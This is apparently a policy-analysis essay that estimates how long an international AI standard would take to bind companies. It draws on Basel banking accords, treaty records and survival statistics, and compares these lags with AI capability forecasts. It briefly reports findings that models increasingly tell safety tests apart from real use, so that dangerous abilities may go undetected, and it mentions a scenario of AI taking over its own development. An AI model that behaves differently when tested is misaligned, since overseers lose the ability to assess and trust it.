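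The case study puts great weight on earlier failures, and the researcher expects a Basel-like effort on AI to be less successful unless there are numerous warnings that fall short of catastrophe. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of July 2026 could be such warnings. Amodei says the first of them changed his mind about the need to slow down, but he admits that it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Herstatt's failure left foreign banks with real losses, and a capital accord still took another fourteen years. The crash of 2008 was far more damaging and led to an agreement much sooner. If governments act in response to the size of the loss, a run of harmless incidents may do less to move them than the researcher hopes.

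The researcher also sees a limit to government by consensus. Basel works with banks that want to stay in business and have a reputation to protect, but some AI risks come from people who intend to cause harm and will not negotiate with a regulator. The researcher still thinks voluntary standards could be useful now, because they would train people, set an agenda and build the organisation a later agreement would need. The Basel Committee did some of that work before 1988.

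### The agreements that never happened

Governments agreed on all the Basel accords in the record, but other attempts at international financial rules failed. In 1992, talks on a common capital standard for securities firms broke down, partly because American regulators objected. In 2017, the Basel Committee ended a long review of how banks should treat government debt, having reached no consensus for any change. Neither attempt produced a rule to enact, so neither affects an average of how long financial standards take to become law.

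Suppose governments try to agree on ten rules. Six reach a final text after four years and the other four never do. A planner who uses the four-year average for the completed rules to predict when an eleventh will be finished is ignoring a 40% chance that it never will be. Nobody has a reliable count of the failures in finance, partly because many attempts ended in private before there was a proposal to record.

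Broader comparisons have the same problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older ways of checking power, from juries to aircraft flight recorders, and found that almost all began as one small rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. They take this as encouragement for AI companies to start alone. But they chose mechanisms that survived and became well known. The list omits small rules that nobody else copied, so it can't show how often a small rule leads to anything larger.

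Authors can also choose examples because they ended in failure. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) illustrates the danger of slow institutions with late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, two well-known collapses. Liu acknowledges that these are illustrations and do not show that institutions usually fail when technology changes quickly.

The banking record leaves out failed attempts, and this gap matters most at the stage of agreement. Once a text exists, the record is fairly complete, because the Basel Committee tracks every member, including those that are late. Banking is therefore a reasonable basis for estimating how long an agreed AI standard would take to become national law, with more time allowed for a strict duty than for a simple prohibition or a duty to report. It is much weaker evidence about how long the United States and China would take to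 agree on a text, and the completed accords cannot show how likely the two countries are to agree at all.

Failed attempts to regulate AI are still easy to find because they are recent. California's first bill, SB 1047, was vetoed, and Colorado replaced its 2024 law before it applied to anyone. A list compiled ten years from now of the AI laws then in force would probably omit both, making American regulation look faster than it was.

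## A worked estimate of the lag for an international AI rule

According to the Basel Committee, more than two thirds of its members planned in late 2022 to apply all or most of the 2017 package by the end of 2024, and the rest planned to follow in 2025. Three months before the end of 2024, the full set of rules was in force in "more than a third" of members (Basel Committee, 2024). These officials were forecasting their own work, and an outsider might have been less hopeful, since *Hong Kong, India, Turkey lag behind on Basel III framework*, a Risk.net article from autumn 2022, found that only three countries had published final rules.

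In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people who forecast a project from its own plan tend to be too optimistic. They recommended looking first at how long similar projects had taken. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later developed this advice into a method called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a set of past cases, the reference class, and looks at the spread of their results. The forecaster then predicts a typical result for the new case unless there is good reason to expect it to differ.

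### Cases that have not finished

Some members of the Basel Committee still haven't applied the 2017 package. The United States has taken almost nine years so far. It is a censored case, meaning that only the minimum length of the delay is known.

Leaving out censored cases makes delays look shorter, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished. At the end of September 2023, about eight members had started to apply the package's credit-risk rules, all within six years of the agreement. A forecaster who averaged those eight delays would have expected a wait of about five years. Most of the other members were still waiting, and the typical wait turned out to be about seven years.

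The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which two statisticians published in 1958, uses both kinds of case. Medical researchers rely on it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The formula is:

S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ) over every event time tᵢ up to t

- S(t) is the estimated share of cases still waiting at time t.
- tᵢ is a time at which at least one case finished.
- dᵢ is the number of cases that finished at that time.
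- nᵢ is the number that were still waiting, and still under observation, just before it.

A censored case counts in nᵢ only while its status is known, and it never counts as finished. The method assumes that censored cases would have finished at about the same rate as the others.

### The 2017 Basel package

Published start dates help convert the rounded shares in the Basel Committee's summaries into approximate counts. At the end of September 2025, the credit-risk rules were in effect in around 80% of 27 members, which fits a count of 22 (81%). The other five were the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Türkiye and Russia.

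*APAC Banks* (Wu, Shenoi and Lim, 2025) gives start dates for Asia and Australia. ORX, an industry association for operational risk, lists dates for Canada, Switzerland, South Africa and the EU, but these are for the operational-risk rules, which this estimate uses as a stand-in for the credit-risk rules. That leaves Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. Counting all four as having started before the end of September 2023 is an inference, but it gives eight early starters, or 30% of members, close to the "around a third" that the Basel Committee (2023) reported at the time.

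The table applies the formula once a year, starting from the December 2017 agreement. The last column repeats the calculation with the EU's members counted as one.

| End of September | Years since agreement | Waiting before (n) | Started that year (d) | 1 − d ÷ n | Share still waiting | Share still waiting, EU as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.8 | 26 | 8 (all starts so far) | 0.69 | 69% | 58% |
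| 2024 | 6.8 | 18 | 3 | 0.83 | 58% | 42% |
| 2025 | 7.8 | 15 | 11 | 0.27 | 15% | 21% |
| 2026 | 8.8 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 15% | 21% |

For 2024, for example, the share still waiting was (1 − 8 ÷ 26) × (1 − 3 ÷ 18) = 0.58. It first fell below half on 1 January 2025, when ten members started at once, so the median wait was 7.1 years.

The table starts with 26 members instead of 27 because the Committee has not updated Russia's entry since September 2021. Russia therefore drops out after 3.8 years, before the first start in the table. The median would not change if Russia had started early or if it never did.

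According to the Basel Committee's newest figures, the credit-risk rules were in effect in around 85% of members by the end of September 2026, up from around 80% a year earlier. But the new figures leave out Russia, and 22 of 26 members is 85%, so the increase probably comes entirely from the smaller total.

#### Counting the EU once

This estimate counts the EU as one case because the eight EU countries on the Basel Committee all started applying the rules on the same day, under the same EU law. Counting them separately would give one EU decision eight times the weight of a decision by Japan. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* page also lists the EU as a single jurisdiction, alongside 19 countries. Excluding Russia leaves 19 cases.

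The median start date then becomes March 2024, when Japan's large banks started, which is a wait of 6.3 years. If one of the four countries without a known date started later than assumed, the median could be up to about three months later. The share still waiting in 2026 rises from 15% to 21% because the same four unfinished cases are now part of a smaller group. This count is better for forecasting how long governments take to decide.

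Neither count reflects how much each country matters. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) notes that some of the gaps look material when measured by the size of each banking market, with the United States and the United Kingdom both missing. The problem would be worse in AI. Most of the leading developers are American, so a rule in force in fifteen countries but not the United States would miss most of them.

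The lag also depends on which part of the package is measured. At the end of September 2026, only 47% of members had completed all of it, so the median lag for the whole package was still unknown after almost nine years. Nearly all members have announced that their banks must comply by April 2027. If they keep to that, the median will be a little over nine years, two years longer than for the credit-risk rules alone.

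### Treaties

Governments could also put an AI agreement into a treaty, which usually enters into force once a set number of countries have ratified it. KEI, a nonprofit that works on intellectual property, tabulated how long 50 treaties took to enter into force after signature or adoption.

| Type of treaty | Median number of countries required | Mean wait | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 5 | 4.1 years | 3.6 years |
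| Other subjects | 20 | 3.4 years | 1.9 years |

The mean for other subjects is too high because the table misdates the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which entered into force in March 1999, not March 2009. Correcting the date lowers the mean from 3.4 years to 2.9, but the median only from 1.9 to 1.8. With so few cases, the median is the safer figure to use.

The averages also leave out four treaties that were not in force when KEI compiled the table, all of them slower than the averages. Two have since entered into force, the Hague convention on choice of court agreements after ten years and the Beijing treaty on performers' rights after almost eight. The other two, a trade agreement on counterfeiting and a treaty on the design of computer chips, never have.

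A treaty that requires fewer ratifications doesn't necessarily take effect sooner. The 1992 UN climate convention needed 50 ratifications and entered into force in under two years, while an agreement on classifying the images in trademarks needed only five and took twelve years.

The wait for a treaty looks much shorter than the wait for a Basel rule, but it is measured only to the treaty's entry into force, and companies may have no new duty in a country until that country passes its own law. Some countries pass the law before ratifying, so the treaty stage adds nothing to their enactment lag. A country that starts drafting only after the treaty enters into force could pass its law about two years later as a result.

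### AI laws

The AI laws already measured are closer in subject, but there are few of them. Six have started to apply, and they took 4, 8, 12, 12, 45 and 51 months from the first proposal. The median is 12 months.

Four other rules belong in the calculation. New York's law had been waiting for about 21 months by early December 2026, and the EU's two sets of high-risk duties for 67. Colorado's 2024 law will never apply, so it stays in the group as a case that is always waiting. (South Korea's law is missing because it had no single first bill.)

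After the first four rules started, six of the ten, or 60%, had not. New York's law leaves the calculation at 21 months, so five rules remain under observation. When the EU's prohibitions started at 45 months, the share that had not started fell below half, to 0.60 × (1 − 1 ÷ 5) = 48%. The median is therefore 45 months, almost four times the figure from the finished cases alone.

However, four of these ten rules come from the EU's AI Act. If we count the Act once, using the 51 months that its duties for general-purpose models took, there are seven cases, four of which started within a year, and the median drops back to 12 months. Because the result depends on how we count the Act, the set of cases is too small to support an estimate by itself, but it is still useful for estimating the length of single stages, such as the notice period.

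These waits also start from a first proposal, whereas the Basel waits start from an agreed international text. An AI standard would give national officials a text to work from, which might save some drafting time, although the agreed Basel text saved American bank regulators little time after 2017.

### Three scenarios for an AI standard

Suppose governments agree on an AI standard on 1 January 2027. Each scenario below covers one country or bloc. The ranges are judgements informed by the historical record, not statistical intervals.

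| | Existing powers and few firms | Ordinary enactment | Basel-like delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment lag | 3–9 months | 18–36 months | 54–108 months |
| Notice period | 1–6 months | 6–18 months | 6–18 months |
| Total until the rule binds | 4–15 months | 24–54 months | 60–126 months |
| Date on which it binds | May 2027 to April 2028 | January 2029 to July 2031 | January 2032 to July 2037 |
| Enforcement lag | 1–18 months | 1–18 months | 1–18 months |
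| Total until the first formal action | 5–33 months | 25–72 months | 61–144 months |

The low and high totals are the sums of the stages' low and high estimates, respectively. A country is unlikely to be at the same extreme in every stage, so these totals are less likely than the low or high estimate for any single stage.

#### Existing powers and few firms

In the first scenario, an authority already has power over the relevant companies, and the new duty is simple, such as reporting serious incidents. China's internet regulator took three months to turn its draft rules on generative AI into final ones and gave companies five weeks' notice. An American agency would need longer, since consultation on a contested rule takes six months or more, according to Tarullo. The upper limit of nine months also allows some time for drafting.

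The EU's AI Office might be able to use this route for a duty that fits within the AI Act. The American federal government currently can't, because its body that tests AI models has no enforcement powers.

#### Ordinary enactment

The second scenario requires a new law or a major new rule, but nobody manages to block it. American regulators took 31 months to turn the 2010 Basel text into final rules. The EU took 38 months to pass the AI Act, but it had no agreed text to start from.

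American regulators gave the largest banks six months' notice in 2013. Recent notice periods in Europe have been longer. The Swiss government decided in November 2023 to apply the 2017 package from January 2025, about thirteen months later. British regulators published their final rules in January 2026, and most will apply from January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026).

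#### Basel-like delay

The third scenario has the same notice period, but the law is delayed by a costly duty, a change of government or a decision to wait for rivals. The total is 5 to 10½ years. The low end is roughly how long the earliest members took to apply the 2017 package, and the high end is somewhat longer than the United States has taken so far. The medians of 6.3 and 7.1 years both fall in the lower half of that range.

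The Swiss and British dates show that most of this time goes to reaching a decision. Switzerland took almost six years to decide and Britain just over eight, compared with about a year of notice in each.

#### Enforcement, phase-in and agreement

The enforcement lag has the same range in all three scenarios because the record gives little reason to vary it. The lag was at most 42 days under the GDPR, but the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI had led to no public order after 16 months.

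A phase-in of up to two years, like the EU's for older models, seems reasonable for AI. It would not change when the rule first binds.

All these totals assume that a text already exists. If governments were only starting to negotiate, another two to five years would be a fair guess. The Council of Europe took 25 months to negotiate its AI convention, and Basel II took five years from first proposal to final text. The talks could also fail to produce a rule.

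### Choosing between the scenarios

The American record on bank capital gives a rough idea of how often new rules have Basel-like delays. Large American banks first had to meet the Basel I minimum about two and a half years after the international text. Basel III took three years, Basel 2.5 about three and a half, and Basel II almost ten. The wait for the 2017 package is close to nine years so far. The proposal for that package had no start date, as Bautzer and Wilkes pointed out, so a final rule would not necessarily end the wait soon.

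Three of the five packages therefore fit the ordinary scenario and two fit the slow one, with none in between. For a new federal duty on AI developers, it is reasonable to start with odds of roughly three to two in favour of the ordinary scenario, though five cases are very few. The odds should be higher for a duty to report incidents, because it would cost companies little, and lower for a limit on training. These adjustments are a judgement about lobbying that no case in either field tests directly.

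The FSB also found that countries have carried out the reforms agreed soon after the 2008 crisis more fully than later ones, possibly because the crisis was still fresh. An AI standard agreed after a disaster would probably have a better chance of being enacted in the ordinary way than one agreed in a calm year.

A rule meant to cover both American and Chinese developers would not bind both until the slower country adopted it. If each country had an even chance of adopting a binding rule within three years, and the two decided independently, the chance that both would do so would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. They probably would not decide independently. Adoption by one could encourage the other, or each could hold back until the other had acted, as the EU and Britain did with the market-risk rules.

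### Which stage matters most

In the ordinary scenario, the midpoints are 27 months for enactment and 12 for notice, totaling 39 months. Varying one stage at a time, across its full range in all three scenarios, shows how much each stage affects the total.

| Stage changed | Range for that stage | Total until the rule binds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 1–18 months | 28–45 months |
| Enactment lag | 3–108 months | 15–120 months |

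The enactment lag can change the total by 105 months, while the notice period can change it by only 17. Finding out whether an authority in each country already has the legal power to impose the duty would therefore improve the forecast more than better estimates of how long companies need to prepare, which would improve it very little. Where an authority has that power, the midpoint for enactment falls from 27 months to 6, and a hostile legislature or a badly timed election has much less opportunity to delay enactment to 108 months.

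## What the lags mean for plans that assume capabilities by a date

An AI standard agreed on 1 January 2027 could bind companies within months in one country but only after more than ten years in another. Whether that is soon enough depends on when AI systems gain the abilities the standard is meant to control.

### Two forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In November 2026 the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also think that, unless someone deliberately slows development, an earlier milestone will probably arrive in 2027: the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best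 human researchers without AI.

The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027 for the AI researcher, and other simple methods give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters' own model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted any would overturn the main conclusion.

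Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict events, gave a later date. In February 2026 their median date for artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level ability, was 2031, according to a personal newsletter, *AGI Timelines* (2026). A quarter of the forecasts fell in 2027 or earlier. This forecast is ten months old and uses a different definition, so it is best used as an example of a slower path. At least one other group, Sentinel, has since moved closer to the AI Futures Project by bringing its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026).

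Forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability are a weak basis for a deadline because they change so much. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But even the most aggressive version of their model that month gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's estimate.

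Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to give the near forecast serious weight, but 18 months is a short test. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that progress before 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same pace or accelerate dramatically.

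### Plans with dates

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

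Guterres's deadline covers only the agreement lag. If governments finished a text in late November 2027, an authority with existing powers could make it binding between March 2028 and February 2029. Ordinary legislation would take until between November 2029 and May 2032. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance is for the period up to the end of 2027, five weeks after the deadline. The deadline is also ambitious, since the Council of Europe took 25 months to negotiate its AI convention.

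Another deadline, set by the Global Call for AI Red Lines, expires at the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, signed the call in September 2025. They urged governments to agree by the deadline on things that AI must never do, and to have strong enforcement in place. That left fifteen months for all the stages together, while even Basel 2.5 took almost two and a half years to go from its text to its start date. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on such a list. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web.

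In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Reason* magazine objects that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Prohibitions have taken effect quickly once passed, so most of the delay would probably come from finding the votes and getting the president to sign.

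### The chance that a rule binds in time

A rule binds in time if its lag is shorter than the wait for the capability:

chance of binding in time = P(lag < time to the capability)

Both durations are uncertain, so the calculation needs a range of possible values for each. Suppose that governments agree on a text on 1 January 2027 and count both durations from that day. For the lag, take the three scenarios from the worked estimate and treat every length within a scenario's range as equally likely. For the capability, take two forecasts:

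- The near forecast gives an even chance of arrival by the end of 2027, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range.
- The later forecast gives an even chance by mid-2031, based on the Metaculus median.

Neither source gives enough detail to draw a full curve. A simple assumption is that, as long as the capability has not arrived, the chance that it arrives in the next month stays the same. The chance that it is still absent after t months is then:

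0.5^(t ÷ h)

h is the number of months until the chance of arrival reaches one half, which is 12 for the near forecast and 54 for the later one. A rule that takes exactly 24 months has a 0.5² = 25% chance of binding in time under the near forecast and a 73% chance under the later one. Averaging over each scenario's range gives the following results.

| Scenario | Months until the rule binds | Near forecast | Later forecast |
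|---|---|---|---|
| Existing powers and few firms | 4–15 | 59% | 89% |
| Ordinary enactment | 24–54 | 12% | 61% |
| Basel-like delay | 60–126 | 1% | 31% |

The American record on bank capital suggested odds of about three to two in favour of ordinary enactment over Basel-like delay. With those odds, a new federal duty would have a 7% chance of binding in time under the near forecast and a 49% chance under the later one. If governments still had to negotiate the text, which could take two to five years, a duty enacted in the ordinary way would have a lower chance of binding in time: 3% or less under the near forecast and 28–45% under the later one.

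The near forecast is a range. With a 35% chance of arrival before 2028, ordinary enactment would bind in time in 26% of cases, and with a 65% chance, in only 4%. Assuming the same chance of arrival every month is also crude, and probably puts too much weight on the first months of 2027, which makes the fastest rules look less likely to succeed than they are.

An ordinary law would not bind before January 2029. The AI Futures Project thinks there is at least a 35% chance that the capability will have existed for a year by then. On that forecast, such a law has at most a 65% chance of binding in time, however the remaining probability is spread.

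Missing the date matters more for some rules than for others. A ban on building a dangerous system loses most of its value once a company has built one, especially if copies have spread, but a duty to report incidents would still be useful a year late.

### When the two durations are linked

The calculation treats the lag and the arrival of the capability as independent. Suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive in one year or in four, and a rule has a 20% chance of taking nine months and otherwise takes three years. The rule is always in time if the capability takes four years, but only 20% of the time if it takes one, so the overall chance that the rule is in time is 60%. In practice, an alarming capability can speed up lawmaking.

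Now suppose fast progress frightens legislators, raising the chance of a nine-month rule in the one-year case to 50%. The overall chance of a rule binding in time then rises to 75%. Alarm had this effect in the EU, where a scandal over a chatbot led to a binding ban on nudification within months.

Fast progress could also have the opposite effect. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) notes that American politicians tend to describe AI as a winner-takes-all race, in which caution can look unpatriotic. If an impressive new model made governments more afraid of falling behind, and that cut the chance of a nine-month rule from 20% to 10%, the overall chance would fall to 55%.

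Alarm also has to come before the dangerous capability does if a rule is to prevent it. An incident caused by a weaker system can give legislators that head start. But Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling safety tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until after release. It would be a mistake to raise the estimate much on the assumption that a clear warning will arrive in time.

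### Starting earlier

Under the near forecast, a rule that binds a year sooner is twice as likely to be in time. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026), a simulation study published in January, also finds a large benefit from starting early. It models the spread of AI and the share of it that institutions cover as two S-shaped curves, and defines the "social burden" as the area between them while the AI curve is higher.

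Kim based the timing on the EU's AI Act. The Act entered into force 1.67 years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of its duties were to apply two years later. The simulation compares that baseline with two changes.

| Case | Start of the rollout | Length of the rollout | Midpoint of coverage | Reduction in burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.67 years | 2 years | 2.67 years | n/a |
| Start a year earlier | 0.67 years | 2 years | 1.67 years | 64.2% |
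| Halve the rollout | 1.67 years | 1 year | 2.17 years | 30.3% |

The two-to-one advantage of an early start comes mostly from one formula, which puts the midpoint of coverage at the start date plus half the rollout time. Starting a year earlier therefore moves the midpoint a full year earlier, while shortening the rollout by a year moves it six months earlier. Kim derives this ratio before running the simulation, and says the percentages illustrate the model's structure and are not precise predictions.

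Some of the other assumptions are hard to accept. The curve for AI reaches half its final height one year after ChatGPT's release and about 94% by November 2025, so AI is almost finished in the model while it was still improving quickly in reality. Another assumption is that a law written a year earlier would cover the technology just as well. Legislators wrote most of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and in Kim's early case they would have had eight months to write them and bring the law into force.

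Starting to discuss a law early shortens the wait for it only if the later stages do not take up the extra time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, and American bank regulators had the 2017 Basel text for 68 months before they published a proposal. Kim suggests that governments begin with guidelines or other soft law, which is quick but does not bind anyone.

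### Using powers that already exist

Avoiding new legislation improves the near forecast most, raising the chance of binding in time from 12% to 59%. Regulators did this in the 2008 financial crisis, and President Biden tried it for AI in October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to order the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the largest models, including safety test results. He gave the department 90 days to impose the requirement.

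President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. If a president creates a duty without Congress, the next president can remove it the same way. Companies can also argue in court that an old law does not cover AI, and since 2024 the Supreme Court has told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Legislators may therefore prepare best by granting a clear power now and leaving the decision to use it for later. This also requires a law, but it may be easier to pass because it costs companies nothing until an authority acts.

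### Triggers and safety buffers

A trigger is a condition in a rule that brings a duty into force once the condition is met. Legislators can debate the duty in a calm year, and it applies without another vote if the danger appears. In July 2026, Mehta proposed triggers of this kind, modelled on Basel III's buffers, for the AI systems that companies use internally. Mehta's buffers would be extra testing, time and independent audits instead of money, along with limits on a system's access to networks and tools and on how quickly a company can deploy it.

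The size of a model's buffer depends on three measures. One is the weighted total of expert testing hours. Another is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The third, "effective compute-at-risk", estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. A model with 100 units of training compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 scores 40. If its developer isolates it completely, its reach and score both fall to 0, even though someone could reconnect it the next day. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum for the reach of very capable models. With a minimum of 0.1, the isolated model would score 8.

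The system also includes an industry-wide index that tracks how fast compute-at-risk is rising across the leading companies, with benchmark scores and dangerous test results as quicker signals. When the index rises quickly, a public coordinator is expected to tighten every company's requirements, and it can relax them when progress slows. The index covers a period of weeks or a few quarters, because the multi-year cycles used in banking would be too slow. A single dangerous test result can also trigger tighter controls immediately.

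Mehta recognises that companies would have reason to manipulate these measures, as banks did with their own estimates of risk. A company might also hide progress or rush to pass a milestone before the requirements tighten. The remedies resemble those in the 2017 Basel package. Companies would have to publish their own score next to one from a standard table, and outside auditors could check both. The regulator could also misuse the system, for example by using safety reports to spy on companies or to punish those out of political favour. Mehta's protections include a clause that ends the system unless legislators renew it.

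A trigger shortens the wait between a warning and a duty, but not the wait for the first law. Mehta's system would start as a voluntary pilot, and making it compulsory would require a new legal power. If Congress took the usual three years to create that power, the system would have the same roughly 12% chance of binding in time as any other new law. Its main advantage would come after that, when it would shorten the wait for new duties each time the danger changed.

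### Who decides that a trigger has been met

Anthropic already has a voluntary trigger of this kind. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the threshold applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In November 2026 the company and METR gave different accounts of the evidence.

METR, which had access to internal data, published an estimate on 5 November that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

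Both accounts lead to the same result under Anthropic's policy, because the policy counts expected acceleration. Under a law that counted only observed acceleration, the company could argue that the duty had not started. Setting an exact threshold would not resolve this, because the pace itself is uncertain. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If a law set the trigger at twice the historical rate, METR's central estimate would put Anthropic exactly at the trigger, and METR's range would allow for a pace above or below it.

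Outsiders can't easily check who is right. Anthropic published a version without most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help others accelerate their own research. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on the company and on one evaluator it let in. A legal trigger would need a rule for uncertain cases and an authority with its own right to the data. The rule could, for example, start the duty whenever a company can't show that it is below the threshold. That would cause false alarms, so companies would probably fight it.

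### Slowing development

The remaining option is to delay the capability instead of speeding up the law. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In the calculation, a two-year pause starting immediately would raise the chance that ordinary enactment finishes in time under the near forecast from 12% to 48%. Halving the speed of development would raise it to 33%, because the capability would take 24 months instead of 12 to reach an even chance of arriving.

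A mandatory pause would itself take time to become binding. A voluntary pause could start sooner but would need nearly all the leading companies to take part. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. If only some companies paused, the capability would arrive when the fastest of the others reached it, so the delay could be much shorter than the pause.

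A pause would also have to last until the law that follows it applies. If companies stopped for six months while Congress took three years, they could probably start again long before the law applied. Lifland and colleagues argue that not pausing would be worse, because companies are not on course to align an AI researcher of this kind and China could probably steal the method for training it. But governments would have to pass a law during the pause, and the American record on bank capital gives them little reason to assume that the extra time would be enough.

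### The case against haste

An early rule can be worse than a late one if it writes the wrong measure into law. Carvão and colleagues describe this risk as freezing early assumptions into law, and connect it to the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can still change its course but do not know its effects. By the time they know the effects, change has become difficult. Bengio and colleagues also warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

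Thresholds for training compute are the clearest example in AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model carries systemic risk, and so falls under the strictest duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Training compute was a reasonable guide to capability when more capable models usually required larger training runs. Since then, as Bengio and colleagues explain, improvements have increasingly come from refining models after their initial training and letting them use more computing power to produce each answer. A model below the threshold can therefore gain dangerous abilities that its training compute would not indicate.

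The threshold has become less accurate, but it is still useful. Larger training runs continue to produce better models, and the size of a run is easy to check before anyone has tested the model. The European Commission can also correct mistakes by changing the threshold without a new law, or by applying the strictest duties to a model that falls below it.

How quickly to legislate, given the risk of a bad rule, depends on when the capability is forecast to arrive. Suppose legislators wait a year to find a better measure. Under the near forecast, the chance that an ordinary law binds in time falls by half, from 12% to 6%. Under the later forecast, it falls from 61% to 52%, which could be worth accepting for a rule that works. People who disagree about how quickly to legislate may therefore agree about regulation but expect the capability at different dates.

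*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts in mid-2024. They broadly agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce them than on their technical details or scope. The panel was small, and only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, so the survey is weak evidence of what companies think.

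If the experts are right, legislators could pass a simple duty early and leave the measure to an authority that can revise it. They would not have to wait long for the perfect threshold or pass a new law each time the technology changes. The risk is that the companies come to control the revisions, because officials could change the threshold without a vote and companies could lobby them to raise it. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation tends to serve the firms it covers, because each firm has far more at stake than any member of the public.
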